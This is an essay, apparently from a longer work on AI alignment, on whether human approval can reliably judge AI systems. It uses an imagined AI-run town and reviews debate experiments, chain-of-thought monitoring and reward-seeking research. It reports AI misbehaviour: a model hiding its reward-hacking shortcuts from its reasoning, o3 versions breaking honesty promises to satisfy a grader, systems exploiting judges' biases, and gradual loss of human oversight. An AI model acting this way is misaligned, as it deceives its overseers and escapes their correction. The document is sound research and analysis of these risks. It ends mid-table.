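The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information shows people what an option would really be like. Someone who wants to find their favourite ice cream should clear their palate between flavours, even though only their own taste decides the answer. By the same reasoning, a panel's approval of a care home doesn't count as approval of the home itself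 if the panel has seen only the lobby.

In 1994, Sobel raised four objections to full-information theories, which crazy88 and the co-author summarise. A person's outlook changes over time, so they will have many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one can spoil a person's ability to judge the next. The informed self might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubted that someone with all those memories could still judge each life fairly, and thought the process might drive them mad. Finally, an adviser used to a perfect existence might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

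The LessWrong post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, each of whom had developed differently, and let them vote and make trades. This would combine the conflicting voices without requiring any one version to live every life. But no member could compare all the lives, and if most possible versions were mad, most of the parliament would be too. The proposal also doesn't answer the fourth objection.

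Connie Rosati's objections concern how much an adviser can differ from the person being advised. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates them with the example of a person who hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. A fully informed version of her, acting as her adviser, would need empathy to understand her friends' feelings. If the actual person has no empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to follow the advice of an imaginary self who loves it.

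Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity, because anyone who could would be so changeable that they would have no character of their own from which to prefer either. Norlin finds this unproven, and points out that both objections apply to a person who knows everything, not to one who knows as much as she can. Only the second, more modest standard is available for judging a town.

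### Who does the informing?

The modest standard allows a persuasive system to steer people. Suppose there are twenty equally important facts about a housing plan, ten in its favour and ten against, and a resident has time to learn eight. The system can present seven favourable facts and one unfavourable fact without lying. Wen and colleagues' trained model similarly used real sentences from the passage.

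In principle, a person who knew all twenty facts would be safe from this kind of selection. But Sobel's worry about living one life after another suggests that the order in which they learned the facts could still matter. If learning about one way of life changes how a person sees the next, two people could learn the same facts in different orders and reach different verdicts. Railton also requires the informed self to be *vividly* informed, and whoever makes the films decides which facts are vivid.

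The risk is greater still when the system only predicts what residents would approve if they knew more, because no informed resident exists to contradict it. The parliament has a similar weakness, since somebody has to choose its members.

Asking what people would think if they knew more still helps catch approval that depends on missing information. If residents stop approving of their clinic when they learn that it deletes complaints, their earlier approval was weak evidence that the clinic was good for them. Continued approval is encouraging, but less so if the system chose what they learned.

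### Values outside familiar conditions

Even honest and complete information might not be enough. The researcher Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values may work properly only in a small range of situations. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training, and they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to produce a badly wrong result. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of these weaknesses. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human being to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

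Dai mainly worried that a well-meaning AI could cause such failures by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could develop, or offer them pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games and social media. If people asked it to find what they like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. If they asked for its best moral arguments, it might produce some that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

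He also expected people to use AI to change one another's values deliberately, and thought that attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which is much harder. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would also stop people from learning anything that might improve their values.

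One reader thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which it evolved, whereas AI models can fail on adversarial examples that are very close to familiar inputs. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that people can already exploit this, and an AI might do so much more effectively.

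Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standards. This reader expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai replied that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, which can be faulty. For example, an ineffective charity may appeal to donors because it fools whatever part of the mind judges whether they are helping.

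A third argument is a dilemma. If people can never recognise the cases in which their values fail, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, their values as a whole are sound. But people may recognise a failure too late. A gambler may recognise an addiction only after losing the house, and a system that had acted on the gambler's wishes would already have done the damage.

One hopeful suggestion was that an AI with its user's values would avoid corrupting those values, because the user would not want it to. Dai answered that many users would not care enough about the danger. Even a careful AI might be unable to ask its user a question without influencing the answer. It would then have to choose between doing very little and risking corrupting the user's values.

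Dai's argument rests on an analogy, and nobody in the discussion had measurements of how quickly human values break down. The argument is most convincing when an AI searches for whatever people want most, because the search could then select rare failures, as happened with the trap plans. It is less convincing as a prediction about gradual change, which gives people time to compare their experiences and change their minds.

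### Education or corruption?

Forbidding the town's system from ever changing what people value would go too far, since good schools also change what people value. But education and corruption can have the same numbers in a model like Carroll and colleagues'. To show this, they replace Bob with Diana, who is on the couch looking at her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she feels energetic, she wants them and thinks they were right all along. Every number is the same as in Bob's case, although many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. Designers could add information to the model, but they would have to know which information distinguishes the two cases.

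One possible test of whether a system has corrupted people's values is whether the same method could have taught them anything else. Relentless flattery fails this test because it could lead people to any view, unlike a mathematical proof. But children's attachment to their hometown would fail too, since they would have become attached to any town they grew up in, and hardly anyone calls that corruption.

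A girl of fifteen in the town wants to leave school and work in her family's bakery. The system encourages her to study physics instead, and at thirty she is an engineer who is glad she listened. At fifteen she would have given that life a low score, so the initial-reward rule counts against this encouragement, although most people would call it education. But if the system had encouraged her to join the bakery, she might be a baker at thirty, equally happy and just as glad she listened. Neither her later approval nor her lack of regret can show which advice was better. It is more useful to ask whether she had tried both kinds of work, whether the system was honest about what she would give up, and whether she could have gone back.

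In a second case, the system cancels the evening buses to save money and then offers a free course in living contentedly with less. Residents who take it become calmer and stop minding the loss of the buses. The course contains no falsehoods, and attendance is voluntary. A hedonist would rightly count the calm as a benefit. But the residents' satisfaction is now weak evidence of whether the town should run evening buses, and the system had a reason to offer the course instead of running them. The same course would be much less objectionable if the system had kept the buses.

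In the third case, the system gives the panel's twelve members a well-referenced seminar on their first morning about how to recognise a flourishing town. It tells them that quiet streets can be a sign of safety and that visitors often mistake them for a sign of loneliness. By the end of the week, the members approve of streets that would have troubled them on arrival, much as a siren world might seem to teach its inspectors while it wins them over. Sobel's reason for wanting informed judges helps here. If the seminar tells the members something true about these streets, such as that the residents are at a concert, it improves their view of the town. If it only persuades them to care less about whether children play outside, it has changed their standard. The claim about quiet streets could do either, and the members would have to talk to residents to find out which.

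## Giving human judges more help

The panel members who heard the seminar about quiet streets might have judged the streets more accurately if they had spent a second week in the town, consulted a doctor of their own choosing, or heard another AI system argue against the first. Researchers have tested several aids of this kind, mostly on questions whose answers they already knew.

### More time and expertise

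People judge better when they can examine the evidence themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. People who chose between two answers without seeing the story were right 60% of the time, while an earlier group who could read it were right 89% of the time. The two groups worked under different conditions, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much reading the story helps.

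A town takes much longer to examine than a story. In a 40-hour week, the twelve panel members have 480 hours between them, or less than a minute and a half per resident. Staying for four weeks would raise that to just under six minutes. How the panel uses its time probably matters more than how long it stays. It could learn something new from one night in the care home, while three more weeks on the system's tour would mostly provide more of the same evidence.

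Experts can also see things that other visitors miss. A nurse who read the care home's medication charts might notice that the staff sedate residents every afternoon, whereas a lay visitor could think the home was simply peaceful. This kind of expertise corrects factual mistakes, but it does less to settle what counts as a good outcome, as the three psychiatrists' disagreements over mental health replies showed.

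### Critiques written by AI

The panel could ask a second AI system to read each plan and list its faults. This should help when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, if the second system reports that the plan closes the night clinic and cites page 212, a panel member only has to read that page to check.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 plans have a serious fault. The critic finds the fault in 16 of them, but also wrongly objects to 8 of the 80 sound plans. If a panel approves only the plans the critic didn't object to, it approves 76, of which 4 are bad. That is about 5%, compared with 20% if it had approved everything, but the panel has also turned down 8 good plans. To find those, it has to check 24 objections, which is still much less work than checking 100 plans.

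*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports how often both kinds of mistake occurred with language models as judges instead of people. In 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Critics invented objections in at most 1.7% of cases on one set of questions, but in 3.0–10.7% on programming problems. People might be better or worse than language models at spotting an invented objection, particularly one that sounds technical.

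Letting the first system answer its critic may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also used a language model as the judge. The critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge, but when the first system could give a rebuttal, training with that judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge that saw no rebuttal. Without a critic, the first system learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced.

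A critic's blind spots matter more when the planner uses the critic to choose which plans to submit. If the town's system drafts thousands of plans and submits only those the critic doesn't object to, any faults left in them will be ones the critic can't detect. A critic built from the same model as the planner may share many of the planner's blind spots.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that each debater would expose the other's falsehoods, so that lying would be a losing strategy even if the judge knew much less than the debaters.

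Khan and colleagues tested this with 21 human judges, whom they had trained and selected from a group of 30. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters made an argument of up to 150 words and could quote from the story. Software marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

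The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people without help. In a second arrangement, called consultancy, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 78% of the time in this arrangement. In debates, they did equally well whether they read a finished transcript or questioned the debaters between rounds.

When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations. When they chose wrongly after a consultancy, with a single adviser, it was usually because they had failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the adviser as wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.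 A town system that reports on its own work is also a single adviser.

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. With language models as judges, accuracy rose when both debaters became more persuasive, but fell when a single adviser became more persuasive. Rewarding models for being convincing can therefore help judges when the models compete, at least if the judges can verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story.

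Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Weaker language models stood in for human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every set, though Kenton and colleagues point out that the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but brought little or no improvement on the other questions.

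### Debates on contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The claims were controversial, but experts had checked each one against scientific articles. Both the debaters and the single advisers could cite sources.

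Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The single adviser raised it among sceptics, from 59.3% to 64.3%, but lowered it among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. The danger of being misled was greatest for people who started with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of them kept the right answer.

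*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which involved 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person answered a more specific question, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then answered again.

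| Experiment | Accuracy before or without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The 16-point gain in the last row probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started well below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges reached. Those judges had weeks of practice and verified quotations from a text that contained the answer, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants judged one debate each, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

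Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among Carro and colleagues' participants, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. But only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Whoever runs an inspection could treat the rest as undecided, but would then need another way to decide them.

Debaters can also exploit biases in human judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's case exploited a bias. Judges who mentioned the bias in their comments sided with that debater about as often (8 of 13) as judges who noticed nothing (104 of 162). Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater less often (2 of 8, compared with 119 of 188 for everyone else). Eight cases are too few to support a training programme, but they suggest that checking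 whether an argument is consistent may work better than trying to recognise manipulation.

All of these questions had right answers, even when people disagreed about them. Carro and colleagues mention earlier work on subjective questions, which found that a judge can favour whichever debater speaks second, so they had their own debaters write their arguments at the same time. A panel judging a debate about the town could hear it in both orders, or split into two groups that each hear one order. If the verdict depended on who spoke last, the panel would know not to rely on it, even without knowing the right answer.

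### Panels

Using several judges can protect against one judge's mistakes if the others don't make the same ones. If each judge approves a bad outcome with probability *q* and their errors are independent, all *n* judges approve it with probability *qⁿ*. For three judges, this is 12.5% when *q* is 0.5 and about 34% when *q* is 0.7.

The voting rule matters a great deal:

| Chance that one judge passes a bad outcome | All three pass it | At least two of three pass it | All twelve pass it |
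|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.00005% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 78.4% | 1.4% |

If each judge is fooled more often than not, a majority vote is worse than a single judge. Requiring everyone to agree is much safer, but it also blocks good plans. If each member approves a good plan 90% of the time, a panel of three approves it unanimously 73% of the time, and a panel of twelve only 28%.

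These figures assume that the judges err independently. If all the judges share the same error, they all pass a bad outcome or all reject it, so adding judges doesn't help. Partly shared errors are almost as bad. Suppose that 40% of bad outcomes fool every judge, and that each judge independently passes one in six of the rest. A single judge still passes half of all bad outcomes, but three judges unanimously pass 40.3% of them, compared with 12.5% if their errors were fully independent. Adding nine more judges lowers this only to 40.0%.

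Carro and colleagues regrouped some of their participants' answers to see what voting would have achieved. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and a weighted vote reached 65.3%. Most of that improvement came from the debate, because individuals in the combined data were right 61.3% of the time after it and a simple majority added only about one point. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The sample is too small to show whether shared errors explain why the groups did worse than that, but the result gives little reason to expect much from voting alone.

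Talking it over did not help either. Groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion can spread bad arguments as well as good ones, and it makes the members' errors less independent. A panel would be wise to record each member's verdict before discussion begins.

Language models on a jury can have the same problem. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best three-model jury beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top models made most of the same mistakes.

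The town's twelve inspectors read the same reports and follow the same guide, so they will share any errors these cause. Three people who arrive separately, choose their own streets and speak to different residents could be more useful than twelve who tour together. It would also help if some had lived in similar towns and others had worked in hospitals, because they would probably overlook different things.

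### Reading the system's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. If the town system proposed in its notes to cut night staff because visitors never come at night, the panel would learn something it would not see on a tour. This works only as long as training does not teach the system to leave such remarks out.

Google saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

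*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, so the model had not stopped taking them. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run, although one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

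Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same could happen in the town if the panel marked the system down for every worrying remark in its notes and training used those marks. The notes would probably become more reassuring, whether or not the plans improved.

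One precaution is to give the notes to readers whose verdicts are never used in training. These readers could still stop a dangerous plan. But if the designers discard every version of the system that worries the readers and keep the first that doesn't, they are selecting for notes that satisfy the readers. Each rejection makes the notes a little less trustworthy as evidence, so the designers should find out what caused a worrying remark in the notes before trying another version.

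### Judging without an answer key

Khan and colleagues knew what happened in the stories, so they could show that debate helped. Rahman and colleagues had expert verdicts on the COVID-19 claims, and Carro and colleagues had written a true and a false statement for each question. No one has a set of correct verdicts on how well people's lives are going that hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all accept.

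Without such a list, a developer can measure whether an aid changes people's verdicts but not whether it improves them. Suppose the panel approves 60% of plans without help and 75% after hearing debates. The debates may have cleared up unfair suspicions about good plans, or the debater in favour may have been the better speaker.

Khan and colleagues chose their judges and tuned their debaters without using correct answers. They kept judges who tended to agree with one another and explained their choices well, and they tuned the debaters to win. The same methods could be used for questions about wellbeing. But the researchers then used the correct answers to confirm that these methods had produced accurate verdicts. In a dispute about how people should live, judges who agree may share a prejudice, and the winning arguments may only be the ones that appeal to it.

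Debate also depends on one side being wrong and the other being able to expose it. Two debaters who disagree about whether the town should give up some privacy for better medical care may both be honest. The verdict then shows which reasons this panel found weightier. Another panel could reasonably decide the other way, and neither would have made a mistake that more debate could correct.

Besides changing the order of the speakers, designers could still test the panel by putting a report with a known fault, such as a false staffing figure, in its papers and counting how many members catch it. Such tests can reveal an unreliable judge, but a judge who passes them all may still have the wrong values. Hindsight feedback adds information about consequences, though people still have to judge those consequences.

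### What inspectors can check all the same

Many disputes about wellbeing include factual questions. Inspectors can separate these out and give them to people who have the right records and skills.

| Subject | Facts that inspectors can check | What the facts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Deaths, injuries, untreated pain, waiting times, use of sedatives | How much comfort or liberty to give up for a longer life |
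| Freedom | Whether residents can leave, complain, vote and refuse the system's advice without losing anything | How much choice a good life needs |
| Deception | Whether what the system told residents matches independent records | How bad a comforting falsehood is for someone who never discovers it |

The aids are more likely to help with questions in the middle column. If one debater cites rules that let residents refuse the system's housing advice, the opponent can cite twelve people who refused and lost their place on the waiting list. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence that judges can verify, and note that each field needs its own kind of evidence. For a town, this might include hospital records, signed statements and visits to named addresses. If the system keeps all the records, a quotation from them proves only that the system wrote it, so inspectors need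 some sources that the system does not control.

A score built from these facts would have the same weakness as a wellbeing classifier, so it is safer to use them as grounds for rejecting a plan. The panel can reject the year's plan if it finds that the system has lied to residents about their medical results or stopped them from leaving, even if everyone seems happy.

Facts will not settle every case. Suppose the system proposes a 9 p.m. curfew for everyone under eighteen. Two debaters agree, with police and hospital records to prove it, that a trial of the curfew cut serious injuries from 40 a year to 25. They also agree that most of the teenagers hated it, most parents liked it, and no one lied to either group. The panel members now know almost everything they could reasonably ask for, but they may still disagree about whether the curfew makes the town a better place to grow up.

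## People as the last check on whether humanity is flourishing

The panel members have to vote on the curfew even though they disagree about it, and they are the last check because nobody reviews their vote. A whole society could end up in the same position if powerful AI systems ran most of it and people's approval was the only remaining test of whether they were living well.

The case against relying on such a check has four premises:

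1. People approve some outcomes that are bad for people.
2. A capable system can produce such outcomes.
3. The system will be driven to produce them.
4. Nothing behind the judges catches the error.

If all four premises are true, people will at some point approve a bad way of life and go on living it. Experiments support the first premise, since the readers in Wen and colleagues' study approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. The second is also hardly in doubt, because those answers came from small chatbots, and a system that runs a town has many more ways to mislead. The other two are harder to settle.

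### An agent that looks for approval

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents would do whatever they expect their overseer to rate most highly, but he expects their mistakes to be mild. He explains on Arbital that such an agent acts only when an action looks good to both the agent and the overseer. He thinks people would soon notice if a careless overseer's agent did mediocre work, unless the overseer had approved of concealing it.

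Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* says that deference to people follows almost immediately from approval-direction. A system trying to learn everything about its user's preferences might consider taking the user's brain apart, but an approval-directed agent would easily work out that the user doesn't want that.

Even an overseer who knows the facts can encourage an agent to take dangerous risks by the way they rate its actions. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests a very bad rating for a wrong crossing and a small penalty for needless caution. With invented ratings of −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses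 and 0.9 for waiting when the bridge is sound, the expected rating is about −9 for driving and 0.9 for waiting, so the agent waits. A panel that gave full marks to whichever plan turned out best would encourage the town's system to gamble in the same way as the agent that drives.

The more serious worry is that the agent will find actions that get high ratings only because the overseer doesn't understand them. Christiano's answer is to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. The overseer would disapprove of searching for mistakes in the ratings, so the agent wouldn't do it. He did not know whether anyone could build a capable agent this way, and thought this was probably the most important question to pursue. In a comment on a related Arbital essay, he reports that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about robustness, and that the objection concerned how a model that predicts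 human judgements would generalise.

*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends part of the idea by separating judgements of results from judgements of plans. A system rated on results can score well by brainwashing people, because they will be delighted afterwards, but the plan to brainwash them scores badly if people as they are now rate it. In the town, members who voted after the seminar about quiet streets might approve of the streets, but they would probably have rejected the system's plan to talk them out of their worries if they had read it beforehand.

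The essay describes two obstacles. A capable system considers far too many plans for anyone to read, so a learned imitation of the human has to judge them, and the imitation may differ from the real human in ways nobody notices. The imitation is also limited by what the human knows, so it can't assess a plan that relies on physics the human has never heard of.

People who take pride in their honesty are some evidence that the design is possible. Someone who admires an honest friend usually won't trick that friend into thinking them honest, even if the trick would work, because they imagine what the friend would think of the plan. But the essay doesn't explain how to build such an AI system. A commenter also pointed out that if imagined approval stops matching what is good, nothing corrects it.

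### Overseeing a system that knows more

On a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

Choices like this may become common. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that in the most likely dangerous futures, very few people understand the most important fields.

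If the panel refused every plan that it didn't fully understand, it would have to refuse all of them, even a plan to change nothing, because every plan has some consequences that nobody has thought of. Suppose the system proposes a new treatment for the town's water that should prevent 30 deaths a year, and only the system can follow the chemistry. Refusing would protect the town from any hidden fault in the treatment, but if there is no fault, 30 people would die each year who could have been saved.

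Christiano hopes to improve the overseer along with the agent. An early agent would advise the overseer or help design a better one, who could then supervise a more capable agent. He expects this to work if each overseer approves of the next step and can recognise a real improvement.

That condition has to hold many times in a row. If each of 20 upgrades has a 95% chance of preserving sound judgement, and nobody repairs a bad upgrade later, the chance that judgement is still sound after all 20 is 36%. Later overseers might repair earlier mistakes, but a mistaken overseer could approve successors that share the mistake.

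### Does training make a system aim at its judge's verdict?

Christiano's agent aims at approval because its designers want it to. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a system trained with rewards need not aim at them. A reward strengthens the processes in the system that led to it, so a system rewarded for touching a diamond may come to want diamonds without wanting the reward. By the same reasoning, a system trained on the panel's approval might come to care whether the residents sleep well.

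In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner (TurnTrout) imagines a mother who can choose what her son will care about. If he cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work, he has a motive to fool her. If he cares about working hard, he has no such motive, though he can still make mistakes.

Turner therefore rejects approval-directed agents unless they have very few actions to choose from. If an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find actions that exploit the judge's errors. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against a system of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the judge is somewhat smarter. On this view, approval may help teach a system to care about people, but a system that learned to care about approval itself would be dangerous.

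Christiano replied that training will tend to favour systems that aim at reward. Suppose the panel's verdict matches the residents' interests in 950 of 1,000 training cases. A system that always serves the residents wins approval 950 times, while one that predicts the panel perfectly and does whatever the panel will approve wins it 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the second system, but only because the panel is wrong in 50 cases. If the panel were always right, both systems would win approval every time and training would favour neither.

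Another critic argued that Turner's alternative also needs good judges. Designers who can't tell good plans from bad ones during training will reward the wrong behaviour, and the system may learn to care about the wrong things. A defender of Turner answered that an approval-seeking system has to aim at the judge's verdict and also needs a judge who is impossible to fool, while a system that cares directly about the residents needs only the right aim. The critic thought this advantage was illusory, because instilling the right aim already requires a judge who is hard to fool.

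In a later essay, Turner argues that most of what people call "reward hacking" is not evidence of a desire for reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests has found an unintended way to do the task. Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment designed to lead it gradually towards doing so. But Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already read about rewards before training with rewards begins, so that training can strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

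A system can also exploit the panel without aiming at approval. If taking inspectors past the best ward raised the town's rating, training would strengthen that habit, whatever the system's goals were. When new inspectors arrived, a system with only that habit would give them the same tour, while one that aimed at approval would look for whatever would fool them in particular.

### A test of what a system aims at

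Watching a system's behaviour can't settle the matter while its judge rewards the right things, because a system that wants approval and one that wants to do right will then act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, dealt with this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. The method has three steps:

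1. The researchers generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and see whose preference each one follows.

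They don't state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents also have to set the two authorities against each other, because in early trials with documents about only one authority, models tended to assume the others agreed with it.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the authority each model had learned to please. They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the job.

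| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other for the late version, but only about twice as high for the early version. Without the documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so it may already have been acting as though finishing the task was what mattered.

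Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Its behaviour shifted towards those preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33.

This is good evidence that training can produce systems that follow their grader against their developers' wishes. But the tasks mostly involved programming, where training gives unusually clear signs of what earns a reward, and the increase during o3's training was larger on some tasks than others. The results also don't show how o3 would have behaved after safety training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one authority.

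The results don't meet Turner's standard for proving him wrong. He asks for a system that has had ordinary training and must choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward. It must choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in many different settings. It must also try to interfere with the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. The version of o3 that broke its promise did so to finish a task. But the argument about human approval requires less, since a system can harm people by following its judge's mistakes without tampering with the judge.

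To test the town's system, designers could teach one copy that the panel loves choirs while the residents want night nurses, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies funded whatever they had been taught the panel liked, the designers would know that the system served the residents only when the panel happened to want the same things they did. Nobody has yet run such a test on judgements about wellbeing.

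### You get what you measure

Even if the town's system follows its panel's mistakes, the residents are still fairly safe if someone else notices and can fix the problem. For example, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, users had given it feedback and it had an older model to go back to. Christiano's 2019 scenario "you get what you measure" describes how a society could gradually lose this kind of protection.

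He compares persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many methods and keep the ones that work. Helping him decide is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it increases the advantage that quickly measurable goals already have over other goals.

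Institutions use measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A company's profit, for instance, reflects the value it delivers to consumers until manipulating them becomes the easier way to make money. For a while, people notice such problems and correct them with better measures and new rules. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so they hand the corrections over to automated systems that also pursue measurable goals. Millions of systems then resist large reforms that threaten their targets.

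People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They do get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether life is getting better or worse. A country that tries to slow down falls behind its rivals, and its people may see little reason to make that sacrifice, because the systems optimise partly for looking prosperous.

One critic pointed out that companies and governments have always chased what is easy to measure, and societies have usually limited the damage. Another expected AI to improve human reasoning too, which would help people notice the problem. Carl Shulman thought that partial human control would not last, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano himself thought people were more likely than not to avoid catastrophe.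 His scenario describes how safeguards could fail but doesn't measure how often they will.

In the town, this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. In its first year, the system writes the reports, but doctors keep their own records and the panel members come from places the system doesn't run. After ten years, the system also keeps the medical records and arranges the interviews, because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. After thirty years, it runs every town in the region. The panel members learned what a flourishing town looks like in its schools, and none of them remembers any other kind of town.

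By then, the clinics, water and buses all depend on the system. The panel can still reject the year's plan, but nobody else knows how to run the services while the system prepares another. Every annual report shows improvement, some of it probably real. The members have no independent record to compare with the reports and no experience of another way of life, and they can't refuse a plan without disrupting the services. The premise that nothing else would catch the judges' errors was false in the first year but is now true.

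### Three uses of approval

How much damage the panel's errors do also depends on what the designers use its verdicts for.

| Use of approval | What happens to the verdicts | Effect of the panel's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | They adjust the system | The system learns to produce whatever the panel overrates |
| Rule for choosing | They rank finished plans, and the highest-rated one goes ahead | Plans that the panel overrates tend to win |
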